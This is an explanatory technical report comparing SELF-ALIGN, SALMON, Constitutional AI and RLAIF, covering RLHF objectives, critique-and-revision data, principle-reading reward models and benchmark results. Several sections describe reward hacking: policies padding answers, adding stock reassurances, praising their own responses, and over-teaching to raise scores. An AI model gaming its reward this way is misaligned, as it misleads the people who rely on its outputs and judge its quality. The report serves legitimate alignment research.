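# SELF-ALIGN and SALMON Compared with Constitutional AI and RLAIF

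## How chat assistants are trained and where human labels come in

SELF-ALIGN and SALMON are two methods for training a chat assistant from a short list of written principles, with almost none of the human judgements that such training usually requires. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, IBM and the University of Massachusetts Amherst published both in 2023. The most similar method is Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2022 in a paper that also introduced the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). All of these methods change the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but in different places, so the differences between them are hard to see without knowing how RLHF works.

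### From a base model to an assistant

A chat assistant starts as a base model, a neural network that a developer has trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make real text as probable as possible. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it uses that knowledge to continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may produce the answer or five more quiz questions, since web pages contain both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, described this as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

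The most direct remedy is to continue the same training on better text. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model on these pairs, still by next-token prediction. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its human data, and its fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. But good responses are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single correct response to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and RLHF relies on this.

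A developer can also get assistant-like behaviour without training, by putting worked examples, or exemplars, in the prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's question. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate, and the language models continued in the same manner. They often avoided harmful replies too, although the assistant never refused anything in the 14 conversations. Prompting does not change the model's parameters, so the behaviour lasts only while the prompt is present. The prompt also takes up some of the limited amount of text that the model can process at once.

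Context distillation is a way to drop the prompt and keep the behaviour. Askell and colleagues trained a copy of the model to minimise

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the fixed prompt and $X$ is the text that follows it. The original model, with the prompt in place, gives the probabilities $p_0(X \mid C)$. The copy, with parameters $\theta$ and no prompt, gives $p_\theta(X)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's, and it is zero when the two agree. As it falls, the copy's predictions without the prompt get closer to the original's predictions with it.

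Distillation differs from fine-tuning on the text of the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers 1 to 63. A language model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists occur but does not start its next text with 64. Distillation did lower quality slightly, as contractors who compared the two versions preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. In a simpler form of the technique, which SELF-ALIGN relies on heavily, the prompted model writes responses and a model is then fine-tuned on them with the prompt deleted.

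### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF usually begins with an assistant that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The assistant writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person chooses the one they prefer. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

The choices then train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is usually a language model with its last layer, the one that predicts tokens, replaced by one that produces a score. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) The human data contain no scores, only choices, so the developer needs an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

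$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The prompt is $x$, the response that the person chose is $y_w$ (the winner), and the other is $y_l$ (the loser). The score is $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the reward model's parameters. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. So the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the loss

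$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set $D$ of human comparisons and the logarithm is the natural one.

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1.5 and another 0.5, and the person chose the first. The gap is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model gave the person's choice a probability of 73%. The loss on this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the person had chosen the other response, the gap would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training would also adjust the scores more strongly, because the slope of the loss would be 0.73 in size instead of 0.27. A single score has no meaning on its own, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same losses.

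In the last step the assistant, now called the policy, writes responses to a further set of prompts. InstructGPT used about 31,000, with no human labels on any of them. The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r_\theta(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

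The policy is $\pi_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is a frozen copy of the assistant from the start of this step. The outer average is over prompts and the inner one is over the policy's responses. The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes drift from the starting model, with a weight $\beta$ that the developer sets. If the policy gives a response ten times the probability that the starting model gave it, that response carries a penalty of $\beta \log 10$, which is 0.23 if $\beta$ is 0.1. The change improves the objective only if it adds more reward than that.

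The contractors preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The KL penalty is used because the reward model only estimates what people want. The policy is trained to raise the reward model's score, so it will learn to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. Raising the score without improving the responses is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical results. Reward hacking can occur even when the reward model accurately predicts human choices on held-out data, because the policy drifts towards responses that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data. The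 penalty slows this drift but does not correct the reward model's errors.

The usual fix is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen et al., 2023) cites weekly model updates at Anthropic and weekly rounds of human labelling for Llama 2-Chat, Meta's assistant. RLHF therefore continually needs new human labels, because the policy's responses keep drifting away from those already labelled.

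### Why researchers wanted fewer human labels

Human preference data is expensive. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that getting the most out of human data takes hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract. In *Lecture 7* of the accompanying course, he estimates that a single human comparison costs between $1 and more than $10, while a comparison by a language model costs less than a cent. Even at $1 each, the roughly 1.4 million human comparisons used for Llama 2-Chat, according to a table in the SALMON paper, would cost about $1.4 million.

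Human labelers also disagree with each other: two OpenAI contractors who saw the same pair of responses made the same choice 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues thought this quite high for such a complex task, and some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste. The reward model trained on those choices predicted the same contractors' preferences about 72% of the time. It is unclear whether AI labels solve this problem. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. A language model may well be more consistent than 40 contractors, but consistent errors do not average out with more data.

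Human labels can be consistent and still teach a model the wrong behaviour. When Anthropic trained an earlier assistant on human judgements of harm, the crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant became evasive. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave this as one of their reasons for trying another method in *Constitutional AI*. They also objected that nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out their combined effect, whereas anyone can read a list of principles.

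The most ambitious motive for replacing human labels is to supervise models on tasks that people cannot judge. RLHF depends on a person being able to tell which response is better. Sun and colleagues accepted that people could do this for the models of 2023, but they expected later models to take on work beyond human evaluation and feared that such models might learn to please the evaluator at the expense of accuracy. Bai and colleagues hoped that AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, provided that the supervisor's abilities keep pace and it stays aligned with human aims. Replacing human labels with AI labels does nothing by itself to meet those conditions.

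### Constitutional AI, SELF-ALIGN, SALMON and the two meanings of RLAIF

Constitutional AI starts from an assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF on human judgements of helpfulness alone. The assistant criticises and rewrites its own harmful responses under written principles, and is then fine-tuned on the revisions. Next, a language model applies similar principles to choose between pairs of responses, and these choices are used to train a reward model. The abstract claims only that the method needs no human labels identifying harmful outputs. Human labels for helpfulness are still used to train both the starting assistant and the reward model, which learns from AI choices about harm and human choices about helpfulness.

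SELF-ALIGN, from May 2023, is meant to work without that starting assistant. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They had Meta's base model LLaMA-65b answer questions with 16 principles and five exemplars in the prompt, then fine-tuned it on the answers to make an assistant called Dromedary. They counted fewer than 300 lines of human annotation in the whole process, which uses no reinforcement learning. SALMON, from October 2023, adds reinforcement learning, with a reward model that takes principles as input along with the response. Together, the two methods turned the base model LLaMA-2-70b into Dromedary-2.

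Bai and colleagues coined the term RLAIF for the second stage of Constitutional AI, which uses AI comparisons and reinforcement learning. It soon came to cover any training in which a language model supplies some or all of the feedback that people supply in RLHF. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a study from Google, used the term in this wider sense. Its labelling model compared responses to the same prompt, without Constitutional AI's critique and revision. One variant also dropped the reward model, and the language model instead rated each response from 1 to 10 during the reinforcement learning. Human evaluators liked the results of AI and human feedback about equally for summaries and helpful dialogue. The process still involved human writing, since the labelling models had already been through instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning.

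Lambert describes Constitutional AI as one member of the RLAIF family and says the two are confused because both names come from the same paper. In this wide sense, SALMON is also RLAIF, and the SALMON paper calls it that. SELF-ALIGN is not, because it has no reward. This report uses RLAIF in the wide sense except when referring to the second stage of Constitutional AI.

The methods differ in how they produce the first training responses and in what information the reward model receives. In Constitutional AI, an assistant already trained on human comparisons writes the first responses, while SELF-ALIGN uses a base model with principles and exemplars in its prompt. Constitutional AI's reward model receives the prompt and the response, and the principles are used earlier, when the AI labeller chooses between responses. SALMON's reward model also receives the principles, so a developer can change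 them after the model is trained.

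## Producing the first training responses: principles in the prompt or critique and revision

Constitutional AI and SELF-ALIGN both produce their first assistant by fine-tuning a pretrained base model on responses that a language model wrote. They differ in which model writes the responses, and how. In Constitutional AI, an RLHF-trained assistant supplies the text but is not itself fine-tuned on it. The abstract is easy to misread on this point because Bai and colleagues write that they fine-tune "the original model" on its revised responses, but their description of the method specifies a pretrained model.

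### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, an assistant trained by RLHF for helpfulness alone writes the first responses. This helpful-only model tends to do what users ask, even when the request is harmful. Bai and colleagues gave it 182,831 red-team prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful replies. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335.

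The model first answers the prompt. It then follows a pre-written instruction to criticise its answer, for example by identifying anything unethical or illegal in it, and another to rewrite the answer accordingly. Each such pair of instructions is one principle. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, all about harmlessness and many of them nearly alike. The model revises its answer four times, each time starting from the latest version and using a principle drawn at random. The prompt also contains a few worked examples, because the model sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision.

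This gave about 731,000 revisions over four rounds, and Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model on all of them. To preserve helpfulness, they also included two of the helpful-only model's responses to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than an assistant trained with human labels for harm. It was also less helpful than either. Anthropic used this assistant as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

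Bai and colleagues also varied the number of revisions and the number of principles, and scored the revised responses with reward models trained on human comparisons. The harmlessness score rose with each revision, while the helpfulness score fell. From reading samples, they thought the first revision usually removed most of the harm. The number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness. They expected more principles to produce more varied responses, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but did not quantify this.

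Bai and colleagues also tested asking the model for a revision without a critique first. Small models did better with critiques, but for large models the critiques made no noticeable difference. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. In large models, most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the instruction to rewrite. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

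### Principles and exemplars in SELF-ALIGN

SELF-ALIGN has four stages. In the first, the base model LLaMA-65b writes the prompts using Self-Instruct, an existing method in which a language model extends a short list of handwritten tasks. It produced 267,597 prompts from 175 such tasks. Sun and colleagues also added 20 seed questions of types that a model without live data is likely to get wrong, such as questions about future events. The model proposed topics for each type and wrote questions about them, which gave another 99,121 prompts. Sun and colleagues call this addition red-teaming, but none of the 20 seed questions is a request for help with anything harmful.

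In the second stage, the base model answers these prompts with the 16 principles and five exemplars in its prompt. The principles cover much more than harm, including behaviors such as admitting ignorance, asking for clarification and reasoning step by step. Each exemplar shows a question, a short passage of "internal thoughts" and an answer. In one exemplar, the user asks about the weather. The assistant notes in its thoughts that the question needs current information and selects rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 9 (static, meaning that the model has no real-time data). It then explains that it has no weather data and suggests where to look. Given a new question, the base model likewise writes its own thoughts before it answers.

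Some evidence suggests that the base model uses the list of principles and doesn't only imitate the exemplars. Sun and colleagues found that the model used rule 14 extensively on the prompts generated from the 20 added seeds. This rule asks for balanced arguments on controversial topics, and no exemplar cites it, so the model must have taken it from the list.

In the third stage, principle engraving, Sun and colleagues filtered out low-quality responses, leaving 258,878 of about 367,000, and deleted the principles, exemplars and thoughts. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-65b on the bare questions and answers, as in the simpler form of context distillation. They report that the engraved model did better on alignment benchmarks than the prompted one. The training set also included 910 question-and-answer pairs, adapted from another project, to train the model to identify itself correctly. Sun and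 colleagues don't include these pairs in their count of fewer than 300 lines of human annotation.

The engraved model's answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia without addressing the question. The fourth stage, verbose cloning, was meant to fix this. Sun and colleagues gave the engraved model a prompt describing an assistant that writes long, detailed answers, collected 358,777 responses, and fine-tuned the original base model on them to produce the final Dromedary.

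### One question through both procedures

Both papers include the question "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?" Anthropic's helpful-only model first recommended going when the store is busy and taking small items such as candy and batteries. It then criticized this answer as practical advice for committing a crime. In its first revision, it advised against theft and suggested food banks and assistance programs for anyone who could not afford groceries.

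The later rounds added little. The second critique described the response as perfect, and the third recommended stronger discouragement. According to the fourth, talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although no child appears in the conversation. The randomly drawn principle presumably concerned a young audience. The last revision began "Stealing is wrong, and can hurt other people and yourself" and no longer mentioned the law. All four revisions went into the kind of data Anthropic used to train its model.

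In SELF-ALIGN, the base model would choose which rules to apply before writing any answer. Here is an invented thought in the format of the exemplars: "The user asks how to steal, which is illegal. I should follow rules 1 (ethical), 4 (question assessment)." The model would then write its answer, with no harmful draft to revise. Sun and colleagues print the reply of the final Dromedary, which no longer had the principles in its prompt. It declined to help and gave seven numbered reasons not to steal, but did not mention food banks.

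The form of that reply comes from the five exemplars, which can set the style of a quarter of a million training responses. In the weather exemplar, the assistant begins with "As an AI language model", explains what it cannot do, and continues with "However, I can" and a numbered list. Dromedary followed the same pattern in its reply about theft, although no exemplar contains a harmful request.

### How far the claimed differences hold up

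Sun and colleagues say SELF-ALIGN differs from Constitutional AI in three ways: the model chooses its rules before answering, it needs no RLHF beforehand, and all the rules must fit in the prompt.

How much the difference in timing matters depends on whether a model that has read the principles still benefits from revising its answer. Anthropic's experiment without critiques does not settle this, because both versions still revised a finished draft. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it more directly on three instruction-tuned models. Each model answered with all the principles in its prompt, then rated its own answer from 1 to 5 on every principle. If any rating fell below 3, the model wrote a critique and a revision. A larger model, GPT-4.1, judged how often the answers violated a principle.

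| Model | Prompts | Violations with principles in the prompt only | Violations after critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | SafeRLHF | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | HH-RLHF | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | SafeRLHF | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | HH-RLHF | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | SafeRLHF | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Revision helped in every case, but Bell and colleagues had deliberately chosen unusual principles, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. With ordinary principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, GPT-4.1 Mini's violation rate was 0.27% with the prompt alone and 0.20% after revision. Revision seems worthwhile mainly when the model finds the principles hard to follow. It used about five times as many tokens with the unusual principles, though a developer producing training data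 uses these tokens only once.

Models can also learn to criticise themselves better. The same group trained five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to critique and revise their responses under principles that changed from prompt to prompt (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*). A judge model preferred their responses to those of the untrained models with principles in the prompt in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, and to those of untrained models prompted to critique and revise in 66.8% to 86.9%. The trained models wrote much longer final answers, but their advantage was about the same when the comparison excluded the longer ones. Constitutional AI prompts a model to criticise itself without first training it to do so, and therefore misses a substantial improvement.

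On the second difference, Sun and colleagues are right that their method doesn't use RLHF, but they go too far in claiming that self-critique requires it. Bai and colleagues describe the starting model as any model trained to follow instructions. They also expected that a pretrained model could become helpful through extensive prompting, without human feedback, and left this for later work. SELF-ALIGN, published five months later, is close to that idea. Others have since run critique and revision on a model that had only supervised fine-tuning, as described below, although GPT-4, itself trained with RLHF, wrote the fine-tuning data.

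Earlier training on human feedback probably makes the task easier. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study, found that models could avoid harmful outputs on instruction from about 22 billion parameters, and that this ability typically improved with size and RLHF. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) later found the same ability in models with as few as 3.8 billion parameters, and safety training again played a significant role. SELF-ALIGN also relies on this ability, since its base model must apply written rules as it answers. Because the base model has not had this kind of training, SELF-ALIGN uses exemplars and filtering to compensate.

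In 2023, SELF-ALIGN's principles and exemplars took up about 1,800 of the 2,048 tokens that LLaMA could process, so Sun and colleagues capped each answer at 256 tokens. The cap probably contributed to the short answers that verbose cloning had to correct. With Llama 2's context of about 4,000 tokens and better exemplars, Dromedary-2 didn't need verbose cloning. Constitutional AI avoids the problem of long prompts by applying one principle at a time, though four draws can cover at most four of its 16 principles for any one prompt.

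Prompt space is no longer a serious constraint, and the harder problem now is getting the model to follow a long list of rules. Sun and colleagues noted that Anthropic's Claude already had at least 58 rules in 2023. If SELF-ALIGN's prompt grew in proportion, 58 rules would take about 6,500 tokens, and Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, accepts 128,000. But a model can still break many of the rules in its prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku had all 12 SafeRLHF principles in its prompt when it produced the 47.3% violation rate in the table.

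### Dromedary's results in 2023

Sun and colleagues tested Dromedary on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. It scored 69% on the multiple-choice version, then a record and above GPT-4. But they scored each option by asking the model whether it was true or false, and took GPT-4's score from OpenAI, so the two scores are not directly comparable. When the models wrote their own answers, 61% of Dromedary's were both truthful and informative, compared with 53% for LLaMA-65b. Vicuna, a much smaller chatbot trained on ChatGPT conversations shared by users, reached 84%.

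On the HHH evaluation, where a model picks the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses, Dromedary scored 0.83, LLaMA-65b 0.77 and ChatGPT 0.87. Nearly all the gain over LLaMA came from the harmlessness questions, where the score rose from 0.71 to 0.91. Helpfulness and honesty each rose by 0.02, which is about one question, since each category has only about 50.

GPT-4 also compared answers to a set of open-ended questions. It rated Dromedary above text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, and Alpaca, which was trained on that model's outputs, but below ChatGPT and Vicuna. Dromedary was weakest on tasks such as writing and roleplay. Sun and colleagues left human evaluation for future work. They also did not compare Dromedary with an assistant trained by Constitutional AI, so these results cannot show which method produces better training responses.

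Verbose cloning improved written answers but lowered scores on several multiple-choice tests, a drop that Sun and colleagues called the "verbose tax". On the HHH evaluation, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.83, a difference of about four questions out of 200, which is weak evidence of a decline.

Dromedary's published failures include its answers to two questions that closely match examples in the prompt where the assistant admits that it does not know. Asked about the weather in New York, Dromedary recited facts about the city's population. Asked who Zhiqing Sun is, it invented a biography of the paper's first author. The later training did not reliably preserve even behaviour that the prompt demonstrated directly.

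### Critique and revision in small models

Two studies from 2025 tested critique and revision in models far smaller than Anthropic's. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) applied both stages of Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B. A base model cannot easily follow a request for a critique, so Zhang first fine-tuned the model on instruction data written by GPT-4. The model then answered red-team prompts from Anthropic's data and criticised and revised its answers under randomly drawn principles. Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the results. For the second stage, Zhang used 5,000 comparisons made by GPT-4o and a method that needs no separate reward model.

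The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, a relative drop of about 40%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell nearly 10%, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of this loss came in the second turn of the conversation, where the score dropped by a point. The final model also showed signs of collapse, with some answers ending by repeating the same polite closing sentences.

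Zhang traced the repetition to the supervised stage, where many of the revisions contained strings of repeated emojis, and concluded that self-improvement, like reasoning, emerges only in larger models. One run at one model size cannot establish that. The immediate problem was the data, which Zhang had not cleaned before training, whereas Sun and colleagues discarded nearly 30% of their responses. A small model may well produce more text that needs discarding.

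Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-critique without training on the results. They suppressed a single direction in the internal activations of four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to remove the models' tendency to refuse. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

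The two models based on Llama improved the most. One of them, which had also been trained to reason at length, eliminated harmful content in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 identified the harm more often but only added warnings and left the harmful content in place.

Chacón Menke and Tan suspect that removing the refusals damaged some models more than others. Qwen-2.5 lost 20 points on a test of moral judgement and ended up close to chance, while Llama 3.1 lost less than one point. This does not fully explain why some models were worse critics, because Gemma-2 was a worse critic than Llama 3.1 even though it scored higher on the same test after the change (72% against 59%). Being able to judge a described situation is evidently not enough for a model to find the fault in its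 own answer.

These failures matter more in training than in a single conversation, because the model learns to imitate responses with missed harms or garbled revisions. Anthropic found that critiques helped its small models more than its large ones, but those small models had already been through RLHF. Someone starting from a weaker model should check what its critiques catch before training on the revisions. Zhang suggests having a stronger model supervise and clean them, which would bring back the dependence on an existing assistant that SELF-ALIGN was designed to avoid. A stronger critic may also help less than expected, since experiments on writing tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) indicate that a critique's value depends on the model that has to act on it. Neither 2025 study tried SELF-ALIGN's prompt on the same models, so their results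 are no evidence that the prompt would work better with a weak model.

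## Producing the reward: a fixed reward model or one that reads principles

Constitutional AI and SALMON both use reinforcement learning from AI comparisons after supervised fine-tuning. Constitutional AI's reward model computes a score $r(x, y)$ from the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, while SALMON's instructable reward model computes $r(x, y, c)$, where $c$ is a list of principles.

### AI labels for harm in Constitutional AI

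The assistant from the critique-and-revision stage writes two responses to each of the 182,831 red-team prompts. A separate feedback model then receives the conversation, a principle and the two responses, labelled (A) and (B), and chooses one. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for this step and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one of them, the model must choose the less harmful response, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Mixing principles made the reward model more robust than using the same one for every comparison.

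The feedback model was usually a pretrained language model without RLHF training, prompted with a few worked examples. Its label was the pair of probabilities it gave to options (A) and (B), for example 0.8 and 0.2. These soft labels worked much better than labels rounded to 1 and 0.

In a second version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. Bai and colleagues used the helpful-only RLHF model here because it wrote better reasoning. But once it had argued for an option, it gave that option a probability close to 1, and an assistant trained on such labels learned to give extreme responses. They therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The loss explains why this helps. If the label gives response A a probability $p$, and $d$ is A's score minus B's, the loss on the pair is

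$$-\,p \log \sigma(d) \;-\; (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$, or $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.99 pushes the two scores 4.6 apart, compared with only 0.41 for a label of 0.6. The limit doesn't change which response is preferred, but it removes most of the extra reward for moving further toward the preferred kind of response.

The reward model learned from these 182,831 AI labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of its data. To change the principles, a developer has to relabel the pairs and train a new reward model.

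Crowdworkers judged the final assistant less harmful than both the model it started from and an assistant trained on human labels for harm, and it lost little helpfulness. It was almost never evasive. But the comparison with human labels is not quite fair. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer responses that explained their objections over equally harmless but evasive ones. The human labels were collected before that instruction and had rewarded evasiveness. The assistant trained on them also started from a pretrained model, without critique and revision. The result therefore supports the whole procedure but cannot show that AI labels are better than human ones.

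Too much reinforcement learning made the assistant harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-team prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one version rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." This is reward hacking. Comforting phrases presumably score well with a reward model trained to favor harmless replies. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated responses, and they thought this helped, based on reading samples.

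### A direct comparison of AI and human labels

Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels much better. They trained one reward model on human choices and another on AI choices, then used each to train the same small model, PaLM 2 XS. The AI choices came from the much larger PaLM 2 L, which saw every pair of responses in both orders because order affects the choice. Even PaLM 2 L chose the response in the same position after the swap in 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 XS did so in 56%.

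Human evaluators then compared the trained models' summaries and helpful replies with those of the starting model, and rated other replies as harmless or harmful. Because the trained models wrote longer summaries, Lee and colleagues also estimated the results for responses of equal length.

| Evaluators' judgement | Human labels | AI labels | Human labels, equal length | AI labels, equal length |
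|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | 73% | 71% | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful reply better than the starting model's | 64% | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| Reply harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% | 78% | 91% |

AI labels clearly outperformed human labels only on harmlessness. Length accounted for more than half of the summaries' win rate above 50%, whether the reward model had learned from AI or human labels.

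For helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices 76.0% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 67.8%, yet the resulting assistants were equally good. A reward model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how good the assistant trained with it will be.

In the variant without a reward model, the labelling model gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average rating weighted by those probabilities, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those produced with a reward model trained on the same labeller's choices, or an estimated 56% at equal length. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses some of the labeller's judgement and goes out of date as the policy changes. A developer can also change the criteria at any time by rewriting the labeller's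 prompt, which is the flexibility SALMON is meant to provide. However, the labeller must rate every response during training, so Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS as the labeller to limit the computation.

### How SALMON teaches a reward model to read principles

Dromedary-2 starts as LLaMA-2-70b fine-tuned with an improved version of SELF-ALIGN. This model writes two responses to each of about 9,800 prompts and then judges them. Sun and colleagues wrote 10 principles for judging the responses, covering helpfulness and honesty as well as harm. For each principle, they took the model's log-probability of choosing (A) minus that of choosing (B), and averaged the difference over both orders of the responses.

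SALMON also uses a negative version of each principle. Each training example for the reward model contains a prompt, two responses and a random selection of principles, some of them negated. The principle on which the two responses differ most determines which one should score higher.

Sun and colleagues give an example that uses the principles Concise, Ethical and Specific, with Ethical negated so that it tells the AI to avoid content that is free from harmful material. Before the negation, response A scores 2, 3 and 6 on the three principles, and response B scores 1, 5 and 5. A leads by 1 on Concise and by 1 on Specific. B is more ethical by 2, so the negation gives A a lead of 2 on that principle. This is the widest gap, so the reward model learns to score A higher.

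Without the negation, B would win by 2 on Ethical and be labeled the preferred response, although A is better on the other two principles. Adding up the three gaps would give a tie. The rule lets one strong difference override several weak ones, and the reward model is not trained to balance conflicting principles.

Because some principles are negated, the same two responses can have opposite labels under different instructions. A reward model that ignored the principles and scored general quality would get many of these examples wrong, so it has to learn to use the principles. Sun and colleagues also found that negation helped the model understand prohibitions. But the negated principles are not always opposites of the originals. Under the negative version of Concise, the response should avoid the question, which a short response can do as well as a long one.

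During reinforcement learning, the reward model receives three principles for each prompt, drawn at random from a different list of 14. The principle about consistent reasoning is drawn more often for reasoning questions, and the one about ethics more often for red-team prompts. Otherwise, the principles are drawn without regard to what the question needs, which Sun and colleagues name as a limitation.

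### Writing principles against reward hacking

In preliminary runs, the policy learned three habits that raised its score. It gave general advice when the user needed a concrete solution, praised its own answers, and taught too much, for example by adding a similar problem after solving the user's. Sun and colleagues wrote an extra principle against each habit, such as that the policy should avoid commenting on its own response, and gave these to the same reward model without new labels or retraining.

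SALMON tested its remedy for self-praise on pairs of responses from Anthropic's human comparisons of helpfulness. It added a passage beginning "This response perfectly engages with the instruction" to one response in each pair, apparently the one people had rejected. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with the human choice, with and without the passage.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness with self-praise added |
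|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training only, without principles | 71.8% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| With helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 64.1% | 17.3% |
| With harmlessness principles | 59.2% | 71.2% | 15.0% |
| With the prohibition on self-praise | 69.8% | 66.9% | 89.8% |

The prohibition clearly works on the reward model, but SALMON's training caused most of the weakness that the prohibition corrects. Before that training, self-praise lowered accuracy to 56.3%, a little better than chance. Afterwards, with helpfulness principles, self-praise led the reward model to choose the wrong response in more than four pairs out of five. The AI labels are the likely source, since the assistant that made them scored only 20.0% when asked directly to pick the more helpful response in these pairs.

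The 89.8% is also well above the 69.8% the same reward model scored on the original pairs. If it had learned to ignore the praise, the two figures would be about equal. It must be marking down any response that contains praise, and in this test the praise identifies the wrong answer. This helps discourage a habit, but it does not mean the reward model has become better at judging helpfulness.

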